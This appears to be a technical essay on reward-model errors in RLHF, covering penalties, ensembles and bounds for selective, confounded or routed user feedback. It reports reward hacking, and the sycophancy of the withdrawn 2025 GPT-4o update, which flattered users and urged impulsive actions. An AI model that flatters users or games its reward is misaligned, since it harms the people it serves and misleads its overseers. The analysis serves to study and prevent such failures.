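Developers already have several safeguards against errors in a reward model. One is a pessimistic reward estimate, which replaces a reply's score with a lower confidence bound. The data determine only differences between scores, so the bound has to be on the reply's lead over some reference reply. If 60 of 100 people prefer reply A to reply B, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about 0 to 0.8. If 6,000 of 10,000 do, it runs from 0.37 to 0.45. This safeguard deals with sampling error, and with poor coverage if the margin widens for replies unlike any that people compared. It doesn't help when users differ in ways the votes don't show, because B could still be better on average even when there are enough data to make the lower bound on A's lead firmly positive.

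An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately on the same comparisons. The developer uses the lowest score, or subtracts a penalty when the models disagree. Disagreement is a rough sign of scarce data or poor coverage, though models with similar designs may all make the same mistake about an unfamiliar reply. Non-identification doesn't make the models disagree if they all assume Bradley–Terry and a single shared reward, because they will all put A ahead by 0.41. An ensemble could represent this uncertainty only if its members made different assumptions about the people who gave the answers, much as the delphic method compares different worlds that fit the same log.

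The KL penalty is the logarithmic penalty that keeps an offline learner near its logging policy, except that here it keeps the new policy π near a trusted model π_ref, usually the one from which training started. The averaged logarithm is called the KL divergence. If its weight is λ, the best policy gives reply y with probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ).

If the trusted model gives A and B equally often and λ is 1, the system gives A 60% of the time, which equals the minimax-regret share only by coincidence. With λ = 0.1 it gives A 98% of the time, and if λ is 1 but the trusted model gives A only 10% of the time, the new share is 14%. The votes are the same in all three cases, so the penalty does not depend on what they leave unknown.

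Jiang and Xie's objection to the logarithm also applies here. If a system always gives a reply that the trusted model gives once in a thousand times, the KL divergence is 6.9. If the trusted model gives it once in a million times, the divergence is still only 13.8. The χ² divergence is a stronger replacement. It averages the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) itself and subtracts 1, so it is 999 and 999,999 for the same two replies. Using it therefore protects much better against replies that the comparisons never covered, but reveals no more about what users want.

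| Safeguard | Sampling error | Poor coverage | Non-identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic reward estimate | Yes, if the margin is valid | Yes, if the margin widens for unfamiliar replies | No |
| Ensemble | Partly | Partly | Only if its members make different assumptions |
| KL penalty | Limits the effect | Limits the effect, weakly for rare replies | Limits the effect |
| χ² penalty | Limits the effect | Limits the effect more strongly | Limits the effect |

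### Staying near a trusted model

A defender of these penalties can reply that the cause of an error hardly matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how systems that optimise a flawed reward too hard find behaviour that scores well without achieving the intended goal. A system that stays near a model people have already tested is less able to do this, whether the flaw came from too few comparisons, unfamiliar replies or unidentified preferences.

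The mathematics supports this up to a point. If the true value of every reply lies between 0 and 1, then by Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, a policy whose KL divergence from the trusted model is D has an average value at most √(D/2) lower. At D = 0.02 the system can lose no more than 0.1, whatever the true reward is. Few other guarantees require so little of the feedback. At D = 2 the limit is 1, which is no protection, so a developer who wants a useful guarantee has to accept less room for improvement.

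Between these extremes, a KL limit can still allow a bad mistake. An example with β = 5, based on a proof by Gölz and colleagues, has three replies, X, Y and Z. For 97% of users, X is worth 0.2, Y is worth 0 and Z is worth 1. For the other 3%, Y is worth 1 and both X and Z are worth 0. X's average value is 0.19 and Y's is 0.03. But Y beats Z in 3.6% of comparisons and X beats Z in only 3.2%, because the few users who like Y like it strongly. If nearly all the comparisons involve Z, the reward model scores Y above X.

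Suppose the trusted model gives X and Y about equally often and almost never gives Z. A KL limit of 0.69 prevents the system from switching to Z but lets it give Y every time, which lowers its average value from 0.11 to 0.03. Gölz and colleagues prove that such losses can grow exponentially with β. Comparing replies that the trusted model gives would have prevented this mistake, since users favour X over Y in 71% of direct comparisons. Another remedy is Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy within the limit would beat in most comparisons. At β = 5, it guarantees about 40% of the best achievable value, whichever pairs people compared. However, when A and B are the only options and the limit isn't binding, it still gives A every time if A wins 60% of the vote.

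A developer can also use the bounds while staying close to a trusted model, by maximising the worst-case gain over that model across all feasible rewards. If the trusted model gives A and B equally often, the system keeps the even split, because a move in either direction could make users worse off. Under minimax regret, the system would give A 60% of the time. Maximising the worst-case gain makes sense if people have good reason to trust the model's current behaviour, and minimax regret makes sense if that behaviour is only a starting point.

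That trust has to come from something other than the same comparisons. If earlier raters could not see hidden errors, the trusted model may already hide them, and a penalty for departing from it will help preserve that behavior. Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap ratings based on partial evidence with some expensive ones based on the full record. In the CUDA example, even a few raters who knew when error messages had been switched off could supply the comparison that we cannot infer from the other raters' choices.

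## Feedback logs with selective or confounded ratings

The comparisons discussed so far came from people a developer asked to judge. Developers also collect feedback that users of a deployed assistant volunteer, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a copied answer. This feedback costs little to collect and comes from real use, but most users leave none, and the developer does not control which users do.

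Three mechanisms can make such a log misleading. In the diagram below, each arrow means "influences", and the item in italics is missing from the log for some or all replies.

- Selective rating: *satisfaction* → whether the user rates → which verdicts reach the log
- Confounded aims: *the user's aim* → the prompt, and *the user's aim* → the verdict
- Hidden routing: *an unlogged signal* → which reply the user gets, and *the same signal* → the verdict

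Their remedies differ. If every user rated every reply, selective rating would disappear, but confounded aims and hidden routing would remain.

### When users choose whether to rate

Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 replies and users rate 5,000 of them, 4,000 positively. Users were satisfied with 80% of the rated replies, but the share for all replies could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the 95,000 unrated replies satisfied anyone, to 99%, if they all did. As with the support log, the width of the bounds is the outcome's range times the share of outcomes that are unobserved. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) applies this rule to ratings.

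The developer can narrow this range with the marginal sensitivity model by treating the user's decision to rate as the action. Users rate 5% of replies. If satisfaction changes the odds of rating by at most a factor of 2 from the odds at that rate, each rated reply stands for between 10.5 and 39 replies. The 1,000 thumbs-down therefore represent between 10,500 and 39,000 dissatisfied users, and the satisfied share lies between 61% and 89.5%.

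Now suppose a second model also gives 100,000 replies and gets 5,000 ratings, 4,200 of them positive.

| Assumption about who rates | First model, satisfied | Second model, satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4–99% | 4.2–99.2% |
| Satisfaction changes the odds of rating by at most a factor of 2 | 61–89.5% | 68.8–91.6% |
| Dissatisfied users are at least as likely to rate | 80–99% | 84–99.2% |
| Rating is unrelated to satisfaction | 80% | 84% |

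The ranges overlap under every assumption except the last, so the log is not enough to determine which model is better. The breakdown value is only about 1.12, which means the second model may be worse if satisfaction can change the odds of rating by more than 12%. A standard test would still favour the second model, since its lead of 4 points is about five standard errors.

At a limit of 2, the second model could be 30.6 points better or 20.7 points worse. Minimax regret would give it 60% of the traffic, and the maximum regret would be 12.3 points. Unlike the support company's split, this one would only add more volunteered ratings, so it wouldn't narrow the bounds.

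A weaker assumption can be enough to compare the two models, even if it doesn't determine how many users either one leaves dissatisfied. If dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate either model, the second model leaves 20% fewer users dissatisfied, whatever that likelihood is. This assumption is plausible when the models differ only in accuracy, but doubtful when one is more flattering, because flattery may make users less inclined to complain about a bad answer.

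### Corrections that assume ratings are missing at random

Most corrections for selective ratings assume that the missing ratings are missing at random, meaning that among replies with the same recorded details, such as the topic, whether a user rates is unrelated to the verdict. Suppose half of the first model's replies concern programming and half concern personal advice.

| Topic | Replies | Ratings | Positive among ratings | Satisfied share if odds change by at most a factor of 2 |
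|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50,000 | 4,000 | 85% | 71–92% |
| Personal advice | 50,000 | 1,000 | 60% | 31–80% |
| All | 100,000 | 5,000 | 80% | 51–86% |

Programmers account for four fifths of the ratings but only half of the replies. Weighting the topics equally corrects this and lowers the estimate from 80% to 72.5%. The correction is right if ratings are missing at random within each topic. A sensitivity analysis would add the last column, which shows how far the estimate could move if they are not. Most of that uncertainty comes from personal advice, where few people leave ratings.

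Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, build a pipeline of this kind at Cisco. It groups conversations by topic, estimates the quality of each group with a statistical model, and weights each estimate by the group's share of all traffic. They cite a deployed system whose estimated quality was 34% based on its ratings and 83% after correction.

They tested several versions on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as a proxy for true quality and simulating which users would leave feedback. The versions with weak prior assumptions missed the true average by 22 to 33 percentage points. The version they recommend, which lets satisfaction affect the chance of rating and adds prior beliefs about how strongly, missed by 4 to 13 points, compared with 25 to 43 for the raw average.

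The weak versions failed because the log does not identify the satisfied share. For each topic, the log gives two numbers, thumbs-up per reply and thumbs-down per reply, but there are three unknowns: the satisfied share, how often satisfied users rate, and how often dissatisfied users rate. In the example of 100,000 replies, the satisfied share is 80% if both groups rate equally often, 92% if dissatisfied users are three times as likely to rate, and 98% if they are ten times as likely.

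An operator cannot get the necessary prior beliefs from the feedback channel alone, although Morandi and Viswanathan suggest otherwise. If 4% of replies get a thumbs-up, it could be that nearly all users are satisfied and 4% of them click, or that half are satisfied and 8% of them click. The prior therefore has to come from other knowledge of users. Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation shows how useful a good prior is, and reporting the answer for a range of priors would show how much the answer depends on the prior.

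Corrections for comparison data rely on similar assumptions. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) ranks language models without the Bradley–Terry formula. It assumes that the chance of a comparison being labelled can depend on the prompt and the pair of models but not on the verdict, and that every pair has some chance of being labelled. Its confidence intervals account for errors in flexible machine-learning estimates, but not for the error that results if the assumption about which comparisons get labelled is false.

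A sensitivity analysis can also separate a hidden factor's two links. Bjelac, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models*, show that the bias from a hidden factor is at most

(scale of the data) × (strength of its link to the outcome) × (strength of its link to selection).

The data determine the scale, but the analyst must justify the two strengths. For the first model's ratings, with no topics recorded, the scale is 0.4, the standard deviation of a verdict that is positive 80% of the time. Suppose a hidden factor such as impatience explains a quarter of the variation in raters' verdicts, a strength of 0.5, and makes the correct weights vary by 50% around their average, also a strength of 0.5. The bias is then at most 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percentage points. If the factor explains only 1% of the variation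 in verdicts and its link to selection is unchanged, the limit falls to 2 points.

### Using transcripts to narrow the bounds

An unrated conversation still leaves a transcript. Chen and colleagues have a language model read every transcript and record a measurement, such as whether the assistant solved the problem, without treating it as the missing rating. They assume only that, among equally satisfied users with the same recorded characteristics, the measurement is unrelated to whether the user rates.

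To see how this helps, suppose the language model marks the problem as solved in 90% of the conversations with a thumbs-up, 30% of those with a thumbs-down and 81% of those without a rating. Under the assumption, the 90% and 30% also apply to satisfied and dissatisfied users who did not rate. If s is the satisfied share among them, then

0.9s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.81, so s = 0.85.

Adding the rated replies brings the overall satisfied share to about 85%. The language model's mistakes do not bias this figure, because the calculation uses its error rates instead of its verdicts. With a five-point rating scale, a yes-or-no measurement would usually leave a range of possible averages, which Chen and colleagues find by solving two linear programs.

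The assumption fails if the measurement also picks up something else that affects rating. For instance, an angry tone in the transcript might predict both an "unsolved" verdict and a thumbs-down click. Chen and colleagues therefore allow equally satisfied users' odds of rating to vary with the measurement by a stated factor. With a factor of 1.25, the example gives a satisfied share of 80% to 89% instead of a single value.

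They tested the method on 3,300 customer-service dialogues from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which independent annotators had rated from 1 to 5. They used language models simulating customers to select which ratings to hide. The bounds on the average rating were 2.05 points apart without the measurements and, on average, 0.23 points apart with them. The midpoint of the narrower range was off by 0.06 points on average, a smaller error than that of any single-number method they compared.

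Asking the language model to answer as a neutral auditor worked better than asking it to imitate the customer. Imitation with a personal profile could predict the rating well, but it was also more likely to carry information about who chooses to rate. Yes-or-no questions about whether the problem was solved gave the narrowest ranges, at 0.16 points.

These results are encouraging, but a width of 2.05 on a five-point scale means that only about half the ratings were missing, whereas in many deployed systems nearly all of them are. The results also don't come from real customers deciding whether to rate. Finally, the midpoint of the bounds may not be close to the true average. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, the bounds ran from 3.893 to 4.132 and the true average was 3.900.

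A developer can also estimate the language model's error rates from a separate sample that experts have checked. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) treats such checks as the source of identification, and converts bounds on a rater's error rates into bounds on how common something is. Suppose the checks in the example show only that the language model marks between 85% and 95% of satisfactory replies as solved, and between 20% and 40% of unsatisfactory ones. The satisfied share then lies between 75% and 93%. Adding more language models to the panel cannot replace the checks, because the models may all make the same mistakes.

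### When a user's aim shapes both prompt and verdict

People who use an assistant for different reasons tend to ask different things and judge replies differently. Suppose learners prefer a long explanation to a short answer in 90% of comparisons, and experienced programmers in 20%, whatever the prompt. Learners write a share c of the prompts about concepts, and programmers write the same share c of the requests to fix a bug. The log records the prompts and preferences but not which users are learners.

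| c | Long reply preferred, concepts | Long reply preferred, bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 70% | 69% | 41% |
| 90% | 83% | 27% |
| 100% | 90% | 20% |

In this example, the type of prompt doesn't affect anyone's preference. But a reward model trained on the log at c = 90% would learn that people want long replies about concepts and short ones about bugs. It would predict new verdicts well as long as the same people kept asking the same questions. If the company offered the assistant to schools, where learners write 90% of the prompts about bugs, short replies would be the wrong choice in 83% of comparisons.

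More ratings from the original users would not reveal the problem. If the developer knows that learners wrote 10% of the logged prompts about bugs but not which ones, the 27% preference for long replies is consistent with learners never preferring them or always preferring them. The share of comparisons that a long reply wins in the schools could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 92%.

Recording each user's aim would solve the problem at c = 90%, because the log contains some learners who asked about bugs. At c = 100% the log contains no such learners, so recording the aim only replaces a hidden confounder with a gap in coverage. Fitting a reward model would then require assuming that learners' tastes carry over from one kind of prompt to another.

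Some recent work called causal reward modelling addresses a different fault. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a reward model's internal representation into a part that may affect the score and a part meant to hold irrelevant features, such as length or flattery. This can stop a system from earning a high score by padding its replies. It does not show whose preferences are missing from the data, and in the example above the users disagree about length itself.

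### When the router uses unlogged information

Many services send each request to one of several models. If the router uses a signal missing from the log, such as a live estimate of difficulty, the models' ratings are confounded in the same way as the support company's success rates. Selective rating adds to the uncertainty.

Suppose a router sends half of 100,000 requests to a model, users rate 5% of its 50,000 replies, and 80% of those ratings are positive. If satisfaction changes the odds of rating by at most a factor of 2, the model satisfied between 30,500 and 44,750 of the users it served. If routing was random, the model would therefore satisfy between 61% and 89.5% of users if it handled every request. If hidden factors can also change the odds of a request being routed to this model by up to a factor of 2, the range widens to between 46% and 92%. The method of Bjelac and colleagues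 allows for hidden factors in who reports an outcome but assumes none in the choice of treatment, so it would suit this log only if the recorded details fully explained the routing.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

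OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good before release, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users.

Randomly assigning users to the new model can identify the update's effect on the number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Selective rating does not bias the estimate of this effect on clicks, but it does affect what we can infer from the clicks about satisfaction. In the earlier example, the update could satisfy exactly as many users as before, 80,000 out of 100,000. If satisfied users become slightly more likely to click (5.25% instead of 5%) and dissatisfied users slightly less likely (4% instead of 5%), thumbs-up rise from 4,000 to 4,200 and thumbs-down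 fall from 1,000 to 800.

Even if every user left a rating, another gap would remain, because a person can be pleased with a reply that harms them. Thumbs ratings record approval at the moment of reading, so they do not identify whether advice about a quarrel or a medicine turned out well. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI similarly said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

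OpenAI's account does not establish how much of the change came from the thumbs data. The company changed several things at once and offers its explanation as an early assessment. It also says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That seems right for finding individual failures, but using the same ratings as a reward is riskier because training then optimizes for whatever gets favorable ratings.

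Replacing users with an automated judge could make flattery worse. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of replies that differed mainly in how much they flattered the user. People preferred the more flattering reply about half the time, while language-model judges preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time.

### Reward models trained on ordinary use

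Several papers from 2026 train reward models on users' ordinary behaviour, so that developers need fewer paid annotators. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues) calls this observational reward modelling. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues) studies actions such as copying a reply. Copying suggests that the user liked the reply, but not copying means little, because people rarely copy casual conversation even when they enjoy it.

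The ImplicitRM method assumes that a user copies a reply only if it is satisfactory and the user is inclined to act. It trains one network to estimate the chance that a reply is satisfactory and another to estimate the chance that the user is inclined to act, then multiplies these estimates to predict the chance of copying. It also uses them to calculate how likely it is that each uncopied reply was satisfactory.

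In tests on three public datasets, ImplicitRM explained more of the variation in true preferences than any of the 15 alternatives. On UltraFeedback, for example, it explained 52%, compared with 15% for a simple model that treated every uncopied reply as bad and 48% for the best alternative. The researchers simulated which users would act, and ImplicitRM's advantage over the simple model was largest when few satisfied users acted.

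The word "unbiased" in the title rests on a proof by Wang, Yang and colleagues that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of satisfaction and action are correct. This is a strong condition, because only the product of the two probabilities can be estimated from the log. If users copy a certain kind of reply 30% of the time, perhaps 30% are satisfied and all of them copy it, or perhaps all are satisfied and 30% of them copy it. The networks' structure and starting point can favour one explanation, and the simulations suggest that they sometimes favour a good one, but nobody could tell from a real log when they had not.

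Bounds would show this ambiguity. If users copy reply A 30% of the time and reply B 20% of the time, A could satisfy up to 80 percentage points more users than B, or up to 70 points fewer. To prefer A with any confidence, a developer would need some limit on how much users' tendency to copy differs between the two replies.

Partial identification has hardly been applied to reward models of this kind. The methods above aim for one corrected score per reply, and ImplicitRM names misclicks and network design as the next problems to tackle but does not mention ranges. Chen and colleagues come closest, but they bound average satisfaction with a service and do not train a reward model. To extend their work, a researcher would have to bound the difference between possible replies to the same prompt, then train a policy against every reward function within those bounds. The linear programs are small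 for one average rating, but no comparably simple calculation exists for all the replies a language model could give.

### Collecting data that narrows the bounds

A developer who runs the assistant can change what the log will contain, most simply by choosing replies at random and asking the users who received them for a rating. Suppose the developer asks 1,000 users and 600 answer, 480 of them positively. With no assumption about the other 400, the satisfied share lies between 48% and 88%. If satisfaction changes the odds of answering by at most a factor of 2, the share lies between 72% and 84%, plus a sampling margin of about 3 points either way. These 600 answers give a narrower range than the 5,000 volunteered ratings, which gave 61% to 89.5% under the same limit, because the response rate was much higher.

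Raising the response rate is therefore more useful than collecting additional volunteered ratings. The developer can also concentrate requests where the bounds are widest. In the table of topics, the overall range was 35 points wide, and personal advice accounted for about 25 of them. If the developer requested ratings only for personal advice and everyone asked responded, the overall range would narrow to about 10 points, apart from sampling error. Frauen and colleagues derive rules for allocating a labelling budget to reduce sampling error and make confidence intervals as narrow as possible. These rules work as intended when the developer's own random choices determine which comparisons get labels.

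The company can address hidden routing by making the router choose partly at random and logging the probability of each choice. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes such logs, where each record includes the probability that the user would see the item shown. Inverse propensity weighting is then unbiased even if the router used signals that the log omits, as long as the logged probability takes them into account and is never zero for a reply the new policy might give. Rare choices remain a problem because a reply with a probability of 1% gets a weight of 100, so a few such records can dominate the estimate. Logged routing probabilities also do not correct for selective rating, because the company does not know each user's probability of clicking.

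When users' aims are confounded with their prompts, the developer needs people to judge replies to prompts they would not normally write. A small study could ask learners and programmers to compare replies to the same randomly chosen prompts. In the earlier example, if learners compared 200 pairs of replies about bugs, the developer could estimate that they prefer long explanations about 90% of the time, with a margin of error of roughly 4 points. The log alone was consistent with any rate from 0 to 100%.

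None of these designs can show whether users benefit, rather than just approve, unless someone measures the benefit. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. A developer could ask a random sample of users a week later whether the advice had worked, or have experts review the full conversation. Some people will not reply, and a week may be too short, but bounds based on those answers would at least apply to the outcome the assistant is supposed to improve.
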